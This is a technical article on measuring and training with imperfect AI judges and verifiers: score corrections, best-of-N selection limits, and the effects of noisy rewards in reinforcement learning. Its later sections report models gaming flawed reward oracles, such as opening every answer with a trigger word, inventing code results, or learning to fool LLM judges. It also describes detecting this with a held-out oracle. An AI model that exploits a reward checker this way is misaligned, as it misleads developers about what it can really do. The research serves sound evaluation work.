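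The method also works for grades. For each pair of grades, the evaluator estimates how often the judge confuses them in each direction. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favoured the middle of a six-grade scale for conference papers. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to about 312, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265. A six-grade scale has 30 error rates to estimate instead of two, so the evaluator needs a much larger calibration set or a scale with fewer grades.

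### Dividing the labelling budget

An evaluator who can collect 200 human labels can split them unequally between correct and incorrect outputs, using the variance formula to see where they are most useful. Errors in the estimated specificity matter more when most outputs are incorrect, and an error rate near 50% takes more labels to estimate than one near zero.

Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten outputs of each kind first to get rough error rates, then choosing the final numbers so that

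m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)).

In the example, the rule gives 119 incorrect and 81 correct outputs, and the margin falls from 11.1 to 10.6 points. The rule assumes q0 and q1 are both close to 1. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 139 incorrect and 61 correct outputs, with a margin of 10.5 points. Both gains are small, so an equal split is a reasonable default here.

Nobody knows whether an output is correct before labelling it, so collecting a chosen number of each kind may mean labelling extra outputs and discarding some. A random sample of 200 would contain about 120 incorrect and 80 correct outputs, almost exactly what the rule recommends. It would also give a direct estimate of the share of outputs that are correct, about 40%, which the Rogan–Gladen formula doesn't use.

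### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, or PPI, in 2023. Instead of estimating two error rates, it estimates how much the oracle overstates or understates the score on average:

corrected score = oracle's score on the unlabelled outputs − (oracle's score on the labelled outputs − human score on the labelled outputs).

Suppose people accept 80 of 200 randomly chosen outputs and the judge accepts 108 of the same 200. The human score is 40% and the judge's score is 54%, so the judge overstates the score by 14 points. If the judge also accepts 54% of another 1,000 outputs, subtracting those 14 points gives a corrected score of 40%.

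A later version, PPI++, controls how much the judge influences the result:

corrected score = human score on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled outputs − judge's score on the labelled outputs).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance, which is about 0.48 here. If the judge's verdicts carry no information, the best value is 0.

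The table shows the margins for a true score of 40%, with 200 randomly chosen outputs labeled and 1,000 others scored only by the judge.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.6 points |
| PPI | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 5.7 points |

Using the human labels alone would be better than applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's scores. PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, but only as much as about 80 more labels would.

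*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that with large random samples, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than PPI unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that for pass/fail verdicts, no standard method is more precise than PPI++ in large samples.

The paper then tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, compared Claude Opus 4's answers with those of three other models, and a random tenth of the votes served as calibration labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula gives an interval of 23 to 26 points for that many labels without a judge. These judges therefore seem to have added no precision. Choosing λ from so few labels may have added some noise.

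The Rogan–Gladen correction can improve on human labels alone, but only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs and scores an unlimited number of them. According to a formula by Lee and colleagues, the judge must then be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help, and at 85% it helps only if the true score is near 50%. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps for true scores between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, it helps between 6% and 94%.

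None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The Arena test counts each user's vote as correct, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably noise in the votes.

### When the test population changes

PPI needs labels from the same population as the outputs whose score it corrects, while the Rogan–Gladen method only needs the judge's two error rates to stay the same.

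Suppose an evaluator measures the selective judge's errors on a set where 40% of outputs are correct, then uses the judge on a new set where 60% are correct. The judge's error rates haven't changed, so it reports 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 60%, which is right. PPI subtracts the 14-point overstatement measured on the old set and gives 52%. PPI++ gives about 46%, because it relies even more on the old labels.

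Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true score of the test outputs at 50% and varied the calibration set's true score from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

This kind of change is common because human labels are expensive, so evaluators reuse them. PPI++ is the better choice if people can label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. If the labels come from an older or deliberately balanced set, Rogan–Gladen is safer, as long as J is high enough to give a useful interval.

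However, the judge's error rates may change too. For example, new outputs may be longer, and the judge may miss more mistakes in long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long outputs, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. This works only for differences the evaluator has thought of, and each group needs enough labels.

### When a correction reverses a comparison

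Reusing one set of labels is especially tempting when comparing models. An evaluator measures the judge's error rates on model A's outputs, then applies them to model B's without paying for more labels. Since the 1 − q0 terms cancel, the corrected difference is simply

difference between the true scores = difference between the reported scores / J.

Suppose both models have a true score of 60%. The judge accepts 90% of A's correct outputs but only 75% of B's, perhaps because B explains its answers in an unfamiliar way. It accepts 30% of the incorrect outputs from both. The reported scores are then 66% for A and 57% for B. Using A's error rates for both models gives corrected scores of 60% and 45%, which widens the false gap from 9 points to 15. Labeling more of A's outputs would make this result look more certain but would not fix the error.

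James Fiedler of Indeed describes a severe case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large, the judge, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. A third of the questions served as the calibration set.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
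|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 | |
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw score from the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, using Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |

The 95% interval for the corrected difference was −49 to −19 points, which excluded the true difference. Most of the error came from a difference in sensitivity, because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's.

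A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had the same sensitivity, to three decimal places, on Gemma 3's answers. This suggests the answers themselves may be the cause. For example, some may have contained too little reasoning once the researcher removed the final answer. An evaluator who notices such a large difference should read some of the rejected answers before choosing a statistical method.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. With twice as many labels, the interval narrowed to 9 to 20 points and still excluded the true lead.

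In mathematics, the warning signs were much weaker. J was 0.397 for Gemma 3 and 0.516 for Qwen 2.5, and the interval for the difference included zero. The true difference between the models' scores was only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction estimated that Gemma 3 was behind by 8.9 points, with an interval of 3 to 16. PPI++ with separate labels estimated that it was behind by 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true difference.

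A statistically insignificant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels. If the judge's sensitivity is lower for B than for A by an amount d, applying A's error rates to B lowers B's corrected score by t·d/J. If B's true score t is 74% and J is 0.5, a 5-point difference in sensitivity lowers the corrected score by 7.4 points, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

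Each model needs some labels of its own, because sharing labels between models is unsafe with PPI++ as well as with Rogan–Gladen. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can transfer a correction from one model to another only if λ equals 1/J, which makes the formula identical to Rogan–Gladen.

Giving both models the same test items and analysing the difference item by item also narrows the interval, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so adds less noise to the difference. It doesn't remove bias caused by using the wrong error rates.

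### How many labels a judge can save

Without human labels, a judge weaker than the models it scores can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, while model B gets the same 80 and 15 more. If the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the key, A scores 95% because it repeats 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, while B repeats only 5 and scores 85%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions if every model gets right all the questions the judge gets right.

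A judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of each model's outputs can still rank two models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that it can overstate one model's score by up to 5 points and understate the other's by as much, so the ranking is certain to be correct only if the true gap is more than 10 points.

Human labels can correct these errors, and the judge can reduce the number needed. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For pass/fail verdicts and random samples, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

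1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. In the earlier example with a true score of 40%, ρ² is 0.35, so 200 labels could be worth at most about 307, however many outputs the judge scores.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of labels an evaluator needs.

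For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, all of the judge's mistakes are false rejects. It then rejects all 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones, so all of its acceptances are correct but only half of its rejections are. ρ² is then 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8.

If the judge's mistakes split evenly between false accepts and false rejects, each label counts for only about 1.25 labels. If they are all false accepts, the judge accepts every output and adds no information. As the model approaches perfect accuracy, the best case approaches 2 labels but never exceeds it.

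A judge that is useful for today's models can therefore save far fewer labels on better ones. Suppose a judge is right on 96% of both correct and incorrect outputs. With this judge, each label could be worth up to 4.5 labels used without it if the model's true score is 80%, but only up to 1.8 if the true score is 96%.

The limit of 2 applies mainly to tasks where judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge with a reliable answer key or test results may make far fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the general version of the theorem allows a factor of up to 4. The limit also doesn't apply to a model that is clearly weaker than the judge.

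In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible factor stayed below 2 on MT-Bench. On MMLU, it was often well below 2 and exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability that a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a pass/fail verdict, raised the factor to just above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B. The theorem doesn't depend on the age of the models.

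Evaluators may need even fewer labels if they don't choose the outputs to label at random. In the example with 200 rejected outputs, all the uncertainty is in the rejections, so labelling those is more useful than labelling accepted outputs. But the evaluator also needs to label some accepted outputs to check that the judge makes no false accepts. Dorner and colleagues divided the outputs into groups before sampling, and found that for the strongest models the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

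The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, by researchers at University College London and Google DeepMind, presents a method that has a small bias but less noise. It estimates the true score and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled outputs. By default, this range is a 75% credible interval, so the true rate lies outside it about a quarter of the time.

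This method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs as one group. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction has the same effect as collecting about 1.4 times as many. This is useful, but the evaluator still needs about 70% as many labels to reach the same error.

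### What to report

A reader needs enough information to check the correction or apply a different one. The table uses the selective judge as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The oracle | Name and version of the judge model, full prompt, temperature and number of runs per output |
| Its error rates on each model's outputs | Sensitivity 90% (95% interval 83% to 94%), specificity 70% (60% to 78%) |
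| The calibration set | 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs from the same model, labelled by experts who didn't see the verdicts |
| The raw score | 54% of 1,000 outputs (51% to 57%) |
| The corrected score and the method | 40% (29% to 51%), Rogan–Gladen |

Fiedler recommends that a comparison of models also give the difference in J with its own interval, and state whether the models shared calibration labels. The report should explain which kinds of uncertainty the intervals include. For example, an interval will be too narrow if it accounts for the choice of test items but not for the size of the calibration set or changes in the judge's verdicts between runs.

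Sometimes the error rates show that no correction will be reliable. In the biology test, the interval for J on Gemma 3's answers ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge's verdicts might have carried no information. It is then better to report the score from the human labels alone, or to say that the evaluation can't separate the models, than to try several corrections and choose the most favourable result.

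When the oracle changes, old and new raw scores are no longer comparable. Suppose the selective judge reported 54% for a model with a true score of 40%, and its replacement has a specificity of 0.9 instead of 0.7. A new model with a true score of 50% would get 50% from the new judge and appear 4 points worse than the old model, although it is 10 points better. If the new judge also scores the old model's outputs, it will report about 42%, which correctly puts the new model ahead.

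The evaluator can measure the new judge's error rates without paying for more human labels by running it on the existing calibration set. This only works if the evaluator kept the old outputs and their labels, not just the scores.

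## Selecting or training on an imperfect oracle's verdicts

Correcting for an oracle's errors can recover the share of outputs that are right, but not which ones they are. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of hard problems, and an oracle with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% accepts 10.8% of its answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula turns this into (0.108 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1%. The oracle is therefore good enough to measure the model but not to choose which answers to use, because more than nine in ten of the answers it accepts are wrong.

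Many systems generate several outputs and keep one that an oracle accepts, or train a model to produce more outputs like the accepted ones. Both methods select incorrect outputs that the oracle mistakenly accepts (false accepts) along with correct ones.

### The limit on sampling until the oracle accepts

Let t be the chance that one attempt at a problem is right. The formula for the reported score gives the chance that the oracle accepts the attempt, and its first term, t·q1, covers the right answers. The share of accepted answers that are right, called the precision, is therefore

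precision = t·q1 / (t·q1 + (1 − t)(1 − q0)).

With q1 = q0 = 0.9, the precision is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50% when one attempt in ten succeeds, and 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 8.3% when one in a hundred does. The precision doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because each attempt has the same chances as the one before. An answer accepted on the 40th attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

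More attempts only make it more likely that the oracle accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after N independent attempts as

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the chance that the oracle accepts any one attempt. The table applies this to problems that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

| Attempts per problem | At least one attempt is right | The oracle accepts an answer | The chosen answer is right |
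|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 68.1% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.7% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100% | 8.3% |

A developer could report any figure in the last row as a "best of 500" result. The 99.3%, usually called coverage or pass@k, is what a user would get if a perfect oracle picked the answer. The 100% comes from using the same oracle to choose the answers and to score them. Only the 8.3% describes the answers a user would receive. To measure it, an evaluator has to score the chosen answers with an oracle that wasn't used to choose them. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct the 100%. It gives 112.5%, because the measured error rates don't apply to outputs that the oracle selected.

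Raising an oracle's specificity improves precision much more than raising its sensitivity. In the example, raising the sensitivity to 100% increases the precision from 8.3% to only 9.2%, while raising the specificity to 99% increases the precision to 48%. A precision of 90% would require an oracle that accepts only about one in every 1,000 wrong answers. False rejects matter less because the model can try again.

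Iyengar also proves that, with N attempts, false accepts lower the success rate by at most N times the false accept rate. With ten attempts and an oracle that accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, the loss is at most 1 percentage point. Selecting from a few attempts with a strict oracle is therefore fairly safe, but selecting from thousands is safe only with something like a proof checker and a correct formal statement.

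### From thin tests to stronger oracles

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan first showed how much this limit matters for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, originally titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"). At the time, many researchers hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by retrying until its program passed the tests.

The researchers used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the oracle and much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs worked. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

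Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. For several of these models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up.

The appendix uses a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B's performance in which 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. Attempts are right 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply that 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right, but only 58% of those accepted on the second and 42% on the third. The chance that an accepted program is right stays the same for each problem, but the problems left after a rejection are mostly hard. Unlimited attempts would raise the share of problems with a right answer from 56% with one attempt to 72%, and the other 28% would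 end with a wrong program that passed.

The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. In this model, if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to give up after two attempts. In the experiments, if a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison.

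The models are now old, but the limit also applies to newer oracles. Iyengar tested six kinds of oracle on public data from mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Adding judges to the majority vote lowered precision there, because false accepts grew by a larger factor than true accepts. Adding judges did not lower precision on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

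Choosing the most common answer also has a limit. Llama 3 8B eventually produced a right answer to 98% of 128 mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43% of them.

Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass coding tests. This is compatible with the earlier result because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose 90% of a strong model's programs are correct and 30% of its wrong ones pass the tests, while 30% of a weak model's programs are correct and 15% of its wrong ones pass. If every correct program passes, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 26% of the weak model's.

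A better oracle raises the limit. *T1* (2025) uses software tools to filter out wrong answers, and proves for a simple yes/no case that higher specificity makes the chosen answer more likely to be right. A developer who can't improve the oracle can label a small pilot sample, estimate the oracle's error rates from it, and use them to choose the number of attempts. In Iyengar's tests, this method came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

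### Why a model can learn consistent errors but not random ones

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, and an automatic oracle gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the oracle is the selective judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and its errors are random. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.9, and wrong answers get 0.3. Training still favours right answers, but the difference in average reward, which is Youden's J, is 0.6 instead of the 1 that a perfect oracle would give. A wrong answer may be rewarded by chance, but the model can't learn to exploit these errors because they don't depend on any feature of the answer.

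*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this implies for a simplified version of training. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. Experiments with a small model writing Python code showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

The result assumes unlimited training, but real training is finite. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of such errors, report that with J at 0.3, the small model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts. It scored 20.8 with clean rewards.

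A consistent false accept is different because the model can learn to trigger it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an oracle that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. Without this flaw in the oracle, one model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", it reached only 64.3%. It still worked through the sums but began its answers with "Certainly". Once every answer earned a reward, training no longer favored correct answers.

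When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Rewarding it also rewarded a bad method, in which the model wrote Python code that it couldn't run and then made up the result.

In the same study, an oracle that accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low caused a plateau. An oracle that accepted these errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

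Consistent false rejects did less harm, because a model could learn to avoid them. When the oracle rejected every answer in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Models never learn to exploit some false accepts. To learn this, a model has to produce the trigger often enough, and the trigger has to earn the reward reliably. A trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete coding tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The share of false accepts didn't grow over 800 training steps.

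### How much performance noisy rewards cost

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors while training Qwen3 8B to write code. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion with wrong answer keys. The table compares both papers' results with those of Lv and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report them, and with the "python" experiment.

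| Study | Errors in the reward | Loss compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues (code) | All of a question's rewards reversed 20% of the time | Under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues (code) | All of a question's rewards reversed 30% of the time | 2.0 points |
| Plesner and colleagues (code) | 10% of individual answers' rewards reversed | 3.6 points at the best checkpoint |
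| Lv and colleagues (mathematics) | Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | 3.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang (mathematics) | Every stored answer wrong | 9.0 points |
| Zhu and Kang (text-to-SQL) | Real annotation errors in 62% of examples | 5.7 to 12.1 points |
| Plesner and colleagues (code) | Verdicts of a small LLM judge | 19.6 points at the best checkpoint |
| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (arithmetic) | Any answer containing "python" accepted | 85.0 points |

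The kind of error explains much of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so the errors partly cancelled out. A wrong answer stored in the answer key, however, rewards the same mistake every time. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the wrong answers were also mistakes that the model already tended to make. The model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the right one, although it ended up less accurate.

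Earlier work had suggested that a model could learn almost as well from a completely wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang checked that key with GPT-5 Pro, algebra software and manual review, and found that 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. Without those right answers, training on the key worked no better than rewarding the model only for using the required answer format.

Findings on moderate noise differ. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced stored answers with the model's most common mistake. Results stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong labels. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Zhu and Kang found no safe level, with an average loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise, though a loss that small could still count as "close to normal".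 If some of the replacement answers were right, the models tolerated less noise than it appears.

Some of the apparent tolerance may be specific to Qwen. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but hardly helped Llama. The Qwen model could complete the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, so it had probably seen many of them before. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

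### Corrections that work and errors they miss

If an oracle's error rates are known, the rewards can be corrected much like a score. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward r with

(r − (1 − q0)) / J.

With the selective judge, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. Right answers then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and wrong ones average 0. The correction must come after each answer is compared with the group average, because that comparison would otherwise cancel it.

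This method needs both error rates and becomes erratic when J is small. Cai and colleagues' other method needs only the false reject rate, which is 10% here. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.1 and rejected ones −0.9. The weights average zero for right answers and −0.6 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely. A small language model re-checks a random sample of the rejected answers during training to estimate the false reject rate.

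Gupta and Joshi report that this second method raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the oracle rejected answers in certain formats. With real oracles, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang tested the method with half the answers in the answer key wrong. Even with the true error rates, it gave no consistent improvement, because its formula assumes that errors don't depend on the question. Four other training methods also failed to help, and only correcting the answer key worked in their study.

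Consistent false accepts are harder to correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* alternated between the faulty oracle and a perfect one. Using the perfect oracle every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger word, but they also learned to solve the problem.

Retraining an LLM judge on known exploits can also help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which retraining reduced the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found other texts that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

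### Comparing the oracle with a second one

The reward curve rises whether the model is improving or exploiting the oracle, because a right answer and an exploit can both earn a reward of 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when the two can't be distinguished using the information available during training. To detect exploitation, a developer therefore needs a second oracle that is not used in training or selection.

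*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made this comparison while training models to answer medical questions. In one run the oracle was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts. Its rewards diverged from the panel's during training. The model's score on the separate HealthBench benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A model trained with a stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts, was still improving when training ended.

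Plesner and colleagues' small judge produced the same pattern. The rewards it gave kept rising, but the share of real tests that the programs passed peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model on weakened versions of an exact oracle and used the exact oracle to score every output. With one overly lenient version, the true score ended up lower than with exact rewards in every repeat of the run.

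In a made-up example, a developer tests a coding model on 200 problems every 100 steps. The training oracle is a small set of tests, and a second oracle is a larger, hidden set written by other people.

| Training step | Training oracle accepts | Second oracle accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 54% | 47% |
| 200 | 68% | 60% |
| 300 | 79% | 61% |
| 400 | 88% | 57% |
| 500 | 95% | 48% |

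The scores differ from the start because one oracle is stricter. The gap can also widen harmlessly, because the second oracle's score rises more slowly if it has a lower J, even when the model is really improving. But as long as both oracles' error rates stay the same, the ratio between the two scores' increases should stay constant.

Up to step 200, the second oracle's score rises by 25 points while the training oracle's rises by 28. At that rate, the second oracle's score should reach about 70% at step 300 and 78% at step 400. It falls 9 points short at step 300, which could be chance with only 200 problems but is a reason to pause and test more outputs. At step 400 it falls 21 points short, which is too large a gap to be chance. The developer should stop trusting the training oracle after step 200 and go back to the model saved there. At step 400, the training oracle accepted at least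 62 programs that the second oracle rejected, and reading some of them should reveal what the model learned to exploit.

The same method works for selection, with the number of attempts in place of training steps. In the earlier example with a 1% success rate, going from 10 to 50 attempts per problem raises the share of problems where the oracle accepts an answer from 68% to almost 100%, but the share where the accepted answer is right rises only from 5.7% to 8.3%.

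A second LLM judge may not be independent enough to check the first. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained on LLM judges' verdicts and learned to fool even the stronger judge meant to check them. One of these models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

Even a good second oracle becomes less independent if the developer uses it to choose when to stop training. The model saved at step 200 may have scored 60% partly because of lucky verdicts, so the developer should measure the final score on new problems.
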